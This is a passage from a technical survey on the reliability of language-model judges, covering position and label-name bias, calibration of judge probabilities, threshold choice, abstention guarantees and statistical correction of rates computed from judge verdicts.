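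Direct comparison recovered much of the lost information when there were two answers. On 7,000 pairs, it reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and increased recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%, though 500 easy pairs raised the recovery figures. Where the grades had tied but the reference had a winner, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time. With four answers, however, comparing every pair takes six calls instead of the four needed to grade them separately. In a stricter test that accounted for token count, comparing every pair did worse than separate grading for both GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.

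Landesberg used the grades that GPT-5 wrote. Rescaling those grades can't separate tied answers. Using the probabilities to calculate expected grades might have broken many of the ties, as it did for Wang, Zhang and Choi, but this remains untested on these prompts.

The overall correlation can still be the right measure for a benchmark that compares whole models over many prompts. Training is closer to best-of-n selection, since methods such as direct preference optimization learn from differences between answers to the same prompt. A judge that rarely distinguishes between those answers would provide a weak training signal, although Landesberg did not test this by training a model.

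### The probability of "Yes" and what the model computes internally

A verifier's probability of "Yes" is also more useful than a plain "Yes" or "No" when people can check only some of its verdicts. If it rejects 100 solutions, they all get the same "No", but the probabilities rank them, so people can choose which to check first. Gulati and Wunder compared this ranking with the one from their classifier of internal activations.

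Two such rankings can have similar AUROCs but differ in how many errors a team finds when it checks only some of the answers. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given error rate, AUROC depends only on the share of errors found, averaged over every possible share of answers checked, from none to all. A team that can check only 5% of the answers needs to know the share of errors found at 5%. For Qwen2.5 7B on school maths, the probability of "Yes" had an AUROC of 0.873 and the classifier 0.858, a difference that could be due to chance. But checking 5% of the answers found 30.8% of the errors when they were ranked by the probability of "Yes" and 40.2% when they were ranked by the classifier.

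The effect on the released answers is smaller than these figures suggest. If a share $\pi$ of all answers is wrong, and checking a share $b$ of them finds a share $R$ of the errors, the error rate among the unchecked answers is

$$\pi \, \frac{1 - R}{1 - b}$$

Here 8.1% of the answers were wrong. Checking 5% of all the answers leaves an error rate of about 5.9% if they are chosen by the probability of "Yes" and 5.1% if they are chosen by the classifier.

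Gulati and Wunder also used the scores to choose which problems should get more computation. They sent the 10% of problems with the lowest scores back to the model, which tried each one five more times and took a majority vote. Both scores did better than choosing problems at random. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose own verdicts were weak, the classifier raised accuracy by 1.2 points more than the probability of "Yes" did. For Gemma 3 12B, whose verdicts were better, the two scores gave the same accuracy.

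The probability of "Yes" needs no training, which makes it safer when the task changes. When Gulati and Wunder tested the classifier on a different set of maths problems, the probability of "Yes" had a higher AUROC than the classifier in five of six cases. The numerical precision and reply limit also changed, so the type of problem may not be the only cause. A developer should test the classifier again after any change to the model or the setup.

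## Effects of label names, option order and grading scale

A verdict can have the right format and still depend on something irrelevant, such as which answer came first in the prompt or whether a label is called "yes" or "1". Format validation can't detect this, but a developer can by changing only the irrelevant feature and running the judge again.

### Option letters and list positions

When a prompt lists options as A, B, C and D, a model may favour one letter regardless of the text next to it. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) showed this by moving every correct answer in MMLU to the same letter. A 30-billion-parameter Llama model scored 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% when the answer was always A, and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5's score ranged from 60.9% when the answer was always D to 74.2% when it was always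 C.

A model may choose option A too often because it gives the token "A" a higher probability regardless of what the options are, or because it favours whatever comes first in the list. An ordinary prompt can't separate these causes because A always comes first. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues therefore shuffled the letters in one test and removed them in another. They grouped questions by the letter of the correct answer, calculated the accuracy for each group, and used the standard deviation of those accuracies to measure bias. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, it was 5.5 points with the ordinary prompt, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters, so the letters caused most of the bias. In some other models, a good deal of bias remained without the letters.

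Removing the letters usually lowered accuracy, though, so it is a poor remedy. Telling GPT-3.5 that the options had been shuffled left the deviation at 6.1, and letting the model reason before answering reduced the deviation only to 4.5.

These models are old, but the problem persists in decision models from 2026. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) cites a test by Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares in which rotating the options changed 37.4% of answers to knowledge questions. Average accuracy stayed flat because gains and losses cancelled out, so it did not reveal the changes.

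### The order of two answers

To test a pairwise judge for position bias, researchers show it each pair in both orders. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, did this with 21 judges on MT-Bench, with the models' separate reasoning switched off. They measured how far the first position's share of wins differed from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. If there were no ties, the Qwen figure means that one position won about 69% of the time.

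A judge can have no overall position bias and still be unstable, if it switches towards the first position as often as towards the second. The flip rate, the share of pairs where swapping the order changes the verdict, measures this instability. The median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions. Llama 3.3 70B's rate was 7.7% on MT-Bench and 25.3% on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more stable on JudgeBench.

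Repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 across repeated runs, among the highest in the study, because it kept favouring the same position.

The direction of the bias is hard to predict. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined comparisons of news summaries in which a judge chose the same position in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position in 794 of 795 such cases, GPT-4o-mini in 273 of 300, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 68 of 106. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. The second sample is small, but it suggests that a correction measured on one task could be in the wrong direction for another.

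### Averaging over orders

Suppose a judge compares answers X and Y, and returns these probabilities:

| Order | First answer wins | Second answer wins | Verdict | Probability of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X first | 0.86 | 0.14 | X | 0.86 |
| Y first | 0.60 | 0.40 | Y | 0.40 |

Swapping the order reverses the verdict. The average probability of X is 0.63, so the averaged verdict is X, but with much less confidence than in the first run.

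With more options, let $\mathcal{I}$ be the set of orders tried, $x_I$ the prompt with order $I$, and $d_I(o)$ the letter next to option $o$ in that order. The averaged probability is

$$\tilde{p}(o) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|} \sum_{I \in \mathcal{I}} p(d_I(o) \mid x_I)$$

Trying both orders of a pair takes two calls. Trying every order of $n$ options takes $n!$ calls, or 24 for four options. Rotating the list takes only $n$ calls and still pairs each option with each letter once.

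The example assumes that the judge's underlying odds favour X by 2 to 1, and that coming first multiplies an answer's odds by 3. X therefore has odds of 6 to 1 when it comes first and 2 to 3 when second. With this multiplier, order reverses a verdict only when the underlying odds are below 3 to 1. This fits the observation in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) that position bias is strongest between answers of similar quality.

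Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities would recover the 2 to 1 exactly, or 0.67 for X. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, can include the same effect. As *DIAL* (2026) explains, it can treat display order as one more variable. If $\theta_X$ and $\theta_Y$ are the strengths of the two answers, and $\beta$ is the advantage of coming first, then

$$\log \frac{P(X \text{ wins})}{P(Y \text{ wins})} = \theta_X - \theta_Y \pm \beta$$

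with a plus sign when X comes first. Here $\beta$ is $\log 3$, or about 1.1.

Averaging works badly when the position effect is very strong. If coming first multiplied the odds by 1,000, X would get 0.9995 when first and 0.002 when second, and the average would be 0.501. A service that rounds to two decimals would return 1.00 and 0.00, which average to a tie. Averaging also can't remove an error that is the same in both orders, such as a preference for the longer answer. Some developers instead address the instability in training by rewarding the judge for giving the same verdict in both orders.

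### Estimating the position prior once

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues reduce the cost with a method called PriDe. It assumes that each observed probability is proportional to a fixed prior for the letter, multiplied by the model's belief about the option next to it. If the orders put every option next to every letter equally often, the beliefs contribute the same amount to each letter's average log-probability. What differs between letters is the prior:

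$$p_{\text{prior}}(d) = \mathrm{softmax}_d\left( \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|} \sum_{I \in \mathcal{I}} \log p(d \mid x_I) \right)$$

The software estimates this prior on a small sample, averages it, and divides the probabilities for all other questions by it:

$$\tilde{p}(o) \propto \frac{p(d(o) \mid x)}{p_{\text{prior}}(d(o))}$$

For the pair above, the prior is 0.75 for the first position and 0.25 for the second. If the judge assigns 0.70 to the first answer in a new pair, dividing each answer's probability by the prior for its position and rescaling so that the two sum to 1 lowers this to 0.44. The verdict changes to the second answer without another call to the judge.

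For 1,000 four-option questions, PriDe takes 1,150 calls if it estimates the prior from 5% of the questions, compared with 4,000 for rotating the options in every question. With few calls, PriDe did better than full averaging on average over 20 models. It mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence.

PriDe needs token probabilities. GPT-3.5 didn't provide them, so Zheng, Zhou and colleagues had to sample 100 answers per prompt. The prior estimated on a sample of questions also has to hold for the remaining ones. It transferred fairly well between subjects, but accuracy could drop slightly when the subjects were very different. Since GPT-4o-mini's preference changed direction, a developer should re-estimate the prior for each new judging task or prompt.

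### The meaning of a label's name

A decision model typically receives a name and a definition for each option. The two agree on ordinary questions, so accuracy doesn't show which one the model follows. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests this by swapping the option names and leaving the definitions unchanged. For a question about whether a person should review an AI agent's work, "no" normally meant "No human attention is warranted." and "yes" meant "A human should inspect this run." After the swap, a model that follows the definitions should return the other name.

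They tested the commercial model Jev and two open-weight models of the same type, Laya and Open-Jev. The table shows how often the swap changed which definition each model chose.

| Names | Laya | Open-Jev | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes/no | 76.9% | 19.5% | 32.5% |
| false/true | 49.7% | 47.8% | 31.9% |
| negative/positive | 48.3% | 23.4% | 4.2% |
| 0/1 | 6.5% | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| A/B | 6.0% | 26.0% | 1.7% |

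With "yes" and "no", the swap lowered Jev's AUC from 0.815 to 0.581 but caused no format errors. AUC here measures how well the scores separate the two classes of input, not how well they separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Running Jev twice on identical inputs changed at most 1.33% of decisions, so randomness explains little of the drop. Laya's AUC fell from 0.938 to 0.232, so its scores mostly ranked the cases in reverse, which moving the decision threshold cannot fix.

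The likely cause is the conventional meaning of the words. Pairs of random strings such as "xg6a6" and "e97ce" changed about as few decisions as 0/1 and A/B. Familiarity added to the effect. For Laya, pairs of opposites it had never used as answers in training raised the flip rate by 41 percentage points over neutral names, and the two pairs it had used added another 16 points. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* cites Azizi and colleagues, who trace the failure to the way the prompt presents the options. A model whose prompt left out the names was unaffected. Tang and Zheng regard the failure as a new case of the sensitivity to label wording already seen in language models.

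Few developers would define "yes" as no, but they can easily create milder conflicts, such as using "positive" to mean that an inspection found a fault. Swapping "negative" and "positive" changed 90.3% of Laya's decisions about invoices but 13.0% of its decisions about security alerts, so a test on one task is a poor guide to another.

Sun and colleagues recommend neutral label names such as 0 and 1, with the meaning given in the definitions. This takes no extra calls. Checking for the problem takes two calls per question and doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Compared with names that agreed with their definitions, neutral names lowered Laya's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) from 87.2% to 83.7%, but did not lower Jev's.

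But names that look neutral may still affect decisions. Using A and B as names changed 26.0% of Open-Jev's decisions, and individual pairs of random strings changed between 2.0% and 31.6%. Neutral names did much worse with more than two options. On 683 questions with 3 to 16 options, replacing the original names with letters lowered Laya's accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%, even though the definitions were still there. General models seem to lose less, since Cook and Song measured a loss of 3 to 6 points for single-letter labels. With many options, descriptive names that match their definitions are safer.

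### Subtracting a prior measured on an empty input

A model may favour a label because it is a common word. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist" on a dataset with equal numbers of both. Solved examples in the prompt also bias the model towards labels that appear often and labels that appear last. In one case, reversing the order of two examples lowered accuracy on film reviews from 88.5% to 51.3%.

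Their remedy, contextual calibration, replaces the input with text that has no content, such as "N/A", and keeps the rest of the prompt. The probabilities the model then gives the labels are its prior. The software subtracts the logarithm of each label's prior from that label's log-probability on the real input, much as GPT-3's developers subtracted the log-likelihood each answer had without the question.

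With one prompt, GPT-3 rated the input "N/A" as 61.8% positive. If it rates a real review as 58% positive, the review scores lower than "N/A", so correcting for this bias makes the verdict negative.

Zhao and colleagues averaged the priors from three empty inputs. This takes three extra calls per prompt, and the average can be reused for every later input until the prompt changes. For the largest GPT-3 without solved examples, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 73.9% on news topics but stayed at 57.8% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

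*Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a case where the method adds bias. If the input has two parts and both are "N/A", a model may predict that the second follows from the first because they are identical. A judge that compares an answer with a passage also takes a two-part input, so it could label the empty version "supported". The correction would then lower the score of "supported" for every real answer.

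### Preferred numbers

Judges that grade on a scale often favour particular numbers regardless of the text. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) measured this by asking models for a random whole number from the grading range. A model with no preference would give every number the same probability. Llama 3.1 8B and Prometheus 2 favoured the highest numbers, Gemma 2 9B favoured the lowest and highest, and Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral 7B usually favoured 1. The preferences changed with the range and the task described in the prompt.

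The correction adjusts each grade's logit $z_y$ by comparing the measured distribution with a uniform one, $U$:

$$\tilde{p}(y) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\big(z_y + \lambda\,(\log U(y) - \log P_{\text{random}}(y))\big)$$

When $\lambda = 1$, this is contextual calibration with the request for a random number as the empty input. The table shows the Spearman correlation with human grades, averaged over the five models. In the last column, the request for a random number came after the grading instructions.

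| Task | No correction | Contextual calibration | Random numbers | With task instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.130 | 0.156 | 0.144 | 0.138 |
| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.368 | 0.350 | 0.380 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.619 | 0.681 | 0.650 | 0.715 |
| Sentence relatedness | 0.563 | 0.628 | 0.581 | 0.617 |

The large gain on sentence similarity comes mainly from Llama, which rose from 0.075 to 0.470. The other four models rose from about 0.75 to 0.78 on average. Contextual calibration, the older method, raised them to 0.77, so it is about as good for most of these models.

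The correction failed on helpfulness. Most of the judges gave 3 too often and 4 too rarely, but they did not favour 3 when asked for a random number, so the correction made 3 even more likely. The correction could fail on other tasks for the same reason, since asking for a random number can reveal a judge's preference for a digit but not a misreading of the rubric.

The method takes ten extra calls per task and none per verdict. It needs logits and a set of graded examples (between 208 and 1,500 in these tests) for choosing $\lambda$. The set can lead to a poor choice, and allowing $\lambda$ values up to 10 instead of 1 lowered the correlation on summaries from 0.380 to 0.314.

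The order in which a rubric lists the grades can affect which grade a judge gives. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds this position bias in judges that grade a single text, and removes it by averaging over different orders of the list. With five grades, grading with every rotation of the list takes five calls per text.

### The range of the scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six language models grade the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They compared the average human and model grades using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the grades are identical and, unlike a rank correlation, falls when one group's grades are consistently higher.

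| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale came first overall and on four of the six types of item, but its lead over the 0–100 scale is small, and each type has only 25 items. Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the numeric range changes how raters use the scale. This may apply to people as much as to models, since the students also agreed with one another least on the 0–10 scale.

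This evidence applies less directly to constrained judges, because the raters could use fractions on every scale. The study therefore compared ranges, not numbers of permitted labels. A schema that allows only whole numbers from 0 to 5 removes distinctions that these raters could make, unless the program calculates the expected grade from the label probabilities.

A judge's grades on different scales are not interchangeable. After rescaling all grades to between 0 and 1, Li, Zhao and colleagues measured how well each model agreed with itself across the three scales. The average was 0.958 on moral choices but 0.740 on MT-Bench, where Mistral 7B scored 0.479. Changing the scale partway through a series of evaluations could therefore be mistaken for a change in the systems being tested. A scale of 0 to 5 is a reasonable default for a new judge, but if people have already graded some examples,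 it is better to run the judge on them once with each scale and compare its grades with theirs.

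## Calibrating verdicts and correcting the rates computed from them

A label probability of 0.98 measures how strongly the model favours one label over the others, which doesn't necessarily mean that 98% of such verdicts are right. The model's training can make the probability too high, and so can the readout, for instance by discarding the probability assigned to synonyms of the labels. Developers can use labelled examples to adjust the probabilities. They can also use them to correct a pass rate computed from thousands of verdicts, which is biased unless the judge's wrong passes and wrong fails happen to cancel out.

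### How training affects calibration

Language models first learn to predict text, and this stage tends to produce calibrated probabilities. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability would improve the model's predictions, so training should already have made this simple change. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind is left. They assume, with partial theoretical support, that training finds these improvements.

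The experiments covered four datasets and models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned before answering. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated with any style of answer. According to the theory, a model can be calibrated only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. That is hard when the answer depends on steps it has not yet worked through.

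Tuning rewards replies that people or a reward model prefer, and those replies may not come with accurate probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models often favour confident replies whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. The resulting overconfidence does not seem to depend on particular training data. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found it on MMLU in several open models, each tuned on a different dataset.

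### Asking the judge for a probability

A developer can also ask the judge to state the probability that one answer is better. Landesberg compared these stated probabilities with token probabilities on 490 pairs of chatbot answers. For the token version, the judge returned only "A" or "B", and the software read the probabilities of the two letters. Landesberg sorted the pairs by the stated probability that A was better and checked how often A was better.

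| Range | Elicited: mean | Elicited: A better | Token: mean | Token: A better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

When the token probability of A averaged 0.98, A was better in only 61% of cases. The average gap across the five bins was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for elicited probabilities. This average counts each bin equally, although most token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8. Weighting by the number of pairs would probably increase the average gap for token probabilities, since those two bins have gaps of 0.29 and 0.37.

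Landesberg therefore recommends using elicited probabilities to decide which verdicts to trust. But that decision depends on ranking verdicts by how likely they are to be correct. Landesberg's test did not measure ranking, and token probabilities did better at it in Cook and Song's experiments. On this evidence, elicited probabilities are better calibrated, but token probabilities are better for distinguishing correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

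The advantage may not hold for every judge. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons disagree, and shows that which method is better can depend on how researchers measure them, even for the same answers. Elicited numbers can also be overconfident. When Landesberg asked a judge for 95% confidence intervals around its grades, the intervals contained the reference score only 74% of the time.

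### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. It divides every label's score $z_y$ by a constant $T$ before the softmax:

$$\hat{p}_T(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_y / T}}{\sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'} / T}}$$

The operation is the same as for the sampling temperature, but the developer chooses $T$ to fit labelled examples. This is usually the $T$ that minimizes the log loss, the average of $-\log \hat{p}_T$ for the correct label, which is large when the model is confident and wrong.

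With two labels, a temperature of $T$ replaces the odds with their $T$-th root. For example, a probability of 0.98 means odds of 49 to 1. A temperature of 2 reduces the odds to $\sqrt{49} = 7$ to 1, and the probability to 7/8, or 0.875.

Temperature scaling doesn't change the most likely label, so accuracy stays the same. With two labels, the ranking of cases by confidence also stays the same, but with more than two it can change slightly. Tang and Zheng describe a matched comparison of two decision systems built on a four-billion-parameter model. After temperature scaling, both had an ECE of 0.05, but their AUROCs were 0.950 and 0.972.

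One constant can be too few. In Landesberg's token results, a temperature of about 8.7 would bring 0.98 down to the observed 61%, but 0.03 needs only about 4.3 to reach 31%. Platt scaling handles this with a second constant that can shift all probabilities towards one label:

$$\log \frac{p'}{1 - p'} = a \log \frac{p}{1 - p} + b$$

Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never decreases, but it needs more labelled examples. None of these methods can help a judge choose between two answers it graded separately. Landesberg applied isotonic regression to GPT-5's grades, and the share of pairs in which the better answer got the higher grade went from 66.3% to 66.5%. A more flexible model that also used other features of the answers lowered the share to 58.8%, because it learned patterns that did not hold on new cases.

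### Why a correction may fail on another task

A fitted temperature describes one judge's errors on one task. *TypedBench* (2026) fitted temperatures for Jev on several questions and got 0.66 for one and 0.21 for another. Jev was underconfident on both, but the first temperature would raise a probability of 0.8 to 0.89 and the second would raise it to 0.999. Judges also differ in which kinds of prompts they are poorly calibrated on. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested eight decision models as judges. Solar and Clef were poorly calibrated on a set of alignment prompts and well calibrated on factual ones, while the reverse was true of Kev.

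In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) show how pooled results can hide such differences. They used Jev to detect ten kinds of failure, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in the output of five open models. The 7,193 cases came from 44 existing benchmarks. For 31 of the benchmarks, they asked a yes-or-no question built from a template and used the probability of "yes" as the score.

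The ECE was 0.047 with all the cases pooled, but the median ECE within single benchmarks was 0.168. Some of that is noise, because a small sample gives a positive ECE even when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated. But noise alone would have given a median of only 0.074, and 24 of the 31 benchmarks had a larger error than chance could plausibly explain.

The pooled figure is low because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a judge gives every case a 0.5 probability of failure on two benchmarks of equal size, and failures make up 30% of the first and 70% of the second. The pooled ECE is 0, but the ECE on each benchmark is 0.2. In the actual data, Jev's average probability differed from the true share of failures by a median of 0.125. It ranked cases well, with a median AUROC of about 0.9 for separating failures from the rest.

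Guo and colleagues tried to correct the mismatch with a standard method that needs no labels and estimates the share of failures from the scores alone, but it lowered the median F1. Faulty reference labels are not the main cause of the mismatch, since the error also exceeded chance on six of the eight benchmarks whose labels had better support. A developer therefore needs some labelled cases from each new task.

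Pooling also hid a difference on StrongREJECT, a set of replies to harmful requests. Across the whole set, Jev and the benchmark's own judge agreed equally well with human labels, with a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.81 for both. On the replies written by GPT-3.5, however, Jev's kappa was 0.67 and the other judge's was 0.79, and no choice of threshold would have closed the gap. Jev's main advantage was its price. One pass over 19 benchmarks cost $0.30, compared with $18.96 for their usual LLM judges.

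### Calibrating grades

Grades need a correction that respects their order. A judge may be too generous, or use only the top of the scale. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, correct this by matching the distribution of the judge's grades to that of human grades. Let $F_J(j)$ be the share of the judge's grades that are $j$ or lower, and $F_H$ the same function for people. The corrected grade is

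$$g(j) = F_H^{-1}\big(F_J(j)\big)$$

Suppose a judge gives 20% of the examples a 3, 50% a 4 and 30% a 5, while people give 20% a 2, 50% a 3 and 30% a 4. The judge gives 70% of the examples a 4 or lower, and people give 70% a 3 or lower, so each 4 from the judge becomes a 3. If the judge returns a probability for each possible grade, the software can convert the grades in this way, keep their probabilities and compute the expected grade.

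Subasic and colleagues compared 17 correction methods with four judges on five datasets, all graded from 1 to 5. Fourteen improved significantly on the raw grades, and quantile matching ranked best overall. Correction also narrowed the gap between small and large judges. But the median Spearman correlation with human grades was 0.494 before and after correction.

Matching the human distribution can therefore make a weak judge look better than it is. A judge that graded at random would also match it after the correction, but its individual grades would still be worthless. A developer should check the error on individual items as well as the distribution.

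### Choosing a threshold from the costs of errors

A program that acts on a probability needs a threshold, which should depend on how costly each kind of error is. Let $p$ be the calibrated probability that a message is harmful, $C_m$ the cost of missing a harmful message and $C_f$ the cost of a false alarm. Letting the message through costs $p\,C_m$ on average, and flagging it costs $(1-p)\,C_f$. Flagging is cheaper when

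$$p\,C_m > (1 - p)\,C_f, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the program should flag every message whose probability of being positive is above 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The common threshold of 0.5 is right only when the two errors are equally bad.

The rule fails if the probabilities are uncalibrated. Suppose calibrating a judge requires a temperature of 2. A raw probability of 0.1 then corresponds to a calibrated one of 0.25, so a program that applies the 0.1 threshold to raw probabilities lets through messages with a risk of up to 25%. It should either calibrate the probabilities first or lower the raw threshold to about 0.012.

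A developer can also skip calibration and choose the threshold that works best on labelled cases. Guo and colleagues fitted a threshold using ten labelled cases per benchmark, which raised Jev's median F1 to 0.793, from 0.706 at a threshold of 0.5. Most of the gain came from a few benchmarks where Jev's scores were too low, and the fitted threshold lowered F1 by 0.025 on the benchmarks with better-supported labels. F1 also implies its own weighting of errors. For calibrated scores, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest achievable F1, however serious a miss is in practice.

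When a decision combines several answers, the program should keep them as probabilities until the end. Guo and colleagues tested rubrics that turned each of Jev's answers into yes or no at 0.5 before combining them. These rubrics did worse than the best single question on nine of ten benchmarks, with a median loss of 0.137 in AUROC.

### Letting a judge abstain

A judge can leave some cases undecided. When Guo and colleagues kept only the half of Jev's decisions furthest from 0.5, the median accuracy rose from 0.793 to 0.933. A developer cannot tell from this how many errors to expect on new cases, but conformal prediction uses human-labelled examples to give a guarantee about those errors.

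For grades, the basic version takes three steps:

1. The judge grades $n$ examples that people have also graded, and the software records the absolute difference for each.
2. For a guarantee of 90%, it sorts the differences and takes the one at position $0.9\,(n+1)$, rounded up.
3. It puts an interval of that size on either side of every new grade.

With 99 examples, the software takes the 90th smallest difference. If that is 1, a new grade of 4 becomes the interval from 3 to 5. As *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) explains, the interval contains the human grade at least 90% of the time, provided that the new cases and the labelled examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The guarantee holds even if the judge is inaccurate, but a poor judge gets wide intervals. All the intervals in this version have the same width. Other versions adapt the width to each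 case, and *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses that width as a measure of the judge's uncertainty.

For labels, the method returns a set instead of an interval. If the set contains only "supported", the judge has decided, and if it contains both labels, the judge has abstained. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) applies this to choosing the best of several answers. The judge first makes a shortlist that contains the human choice with high probability. A second test then picks one answer if the evidence is strong enough, and otherwise the judge abstains or passes the case on.

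With a guarantee of 90% over all cases, fewer than 90% of the decided cases can be right, because the errors may be concentrated among them. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) instead limits the share of wrong verdicts among those the judge returns. It uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact upper limit on an error rate given the number of errors in a sample. For a threshold fixed in advance, 59 accepted verdicts with no errors would show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. The judge sends uncertain cases to a second mode of evaluation before it abstains, which lets it decide more of them. The observed error rate was at or below the target in every configuration tested.

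Both kinds of guarantee fail if the new cases differ from the labelled ones. Jev's probabilities fitted the pooled benchmarks but not the individual ones, and a conformal guarantee based on pooled examples could fail on a single benchmark in the same way.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

A benchmark usually reports an average of many verdicts, and more verdicts do not remove the judge's bias. Suppose a judge flags faulty answers. Let $\theta$ be the true share of faulty answers, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity to faults and $q_0$ its specificity. The judge flags a share $q_1$ of the faulty answers and a share $1 - q_0$ of the sound ones, so the expected raw rate is

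$$p = q_1\,\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used for imperfect medical tests since 1978:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

If the judge flags 12% of the answers, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.80 = 8.75%. At that rate, 875 of 10,000 answers are faulty, and the judge flags about 744 of them. It also flags about 456 of the 9,125 sound ones, for a total of 1,200, which matches the observed 12%.

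The direction of the bias depends on the true rate. This judge overestimates the fault rate when the true rate is below 25% and underestimates it when the true rate is above 25%. Raw rates also understate differences between systems, so a drop in the true fault rate from 40% to 20% would appear as a drop from 37% to 21%.

The corrected rate is only as accurate as the estimates of $q_0$ and $q_1$. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether items from different reviews of the same paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The paper used these rates to correct for the model's errors on 65,704 pairs. If the model had called 5% of a group of pairs similar, the corrected rate would have been 2.2%. One more error among the 94 dissimilar pairs would have lowered it to 0.9%.

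*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* therefore gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. With $n$ verdicts, $m_1$ labelled faulty answers and $m_0$ labelled sound ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0 + q_1 - 1)^2}$$

Extra verdicts shrink only the first term. With unlimited verdicts and 200 human labels on randomly chosen answers, the interval around 8.75% is about ±4.0 percentage points. A weaker judge needs more labels to reach the same precision. With a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and a raw rate of 50%, 200 labels split evenly between the two classes give an interval of about ±10 points.

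In the first example, the 200 human labels alone would estimate the rate to within ±3.9 points, so the judge adds nothing. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives the condition under which the corrected rate is more precise than an estimate from human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 even in the most favourable case, a true rate of 50%. None of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, met this condition on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, but GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, where the judging is easier.

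### Combining many verdicts with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. It starts from the human average on the labelled answers, then adjusts for how the judge's verdicts on those answers differ from its verdicts on all of them. In the version known as PPI++, the estimate is

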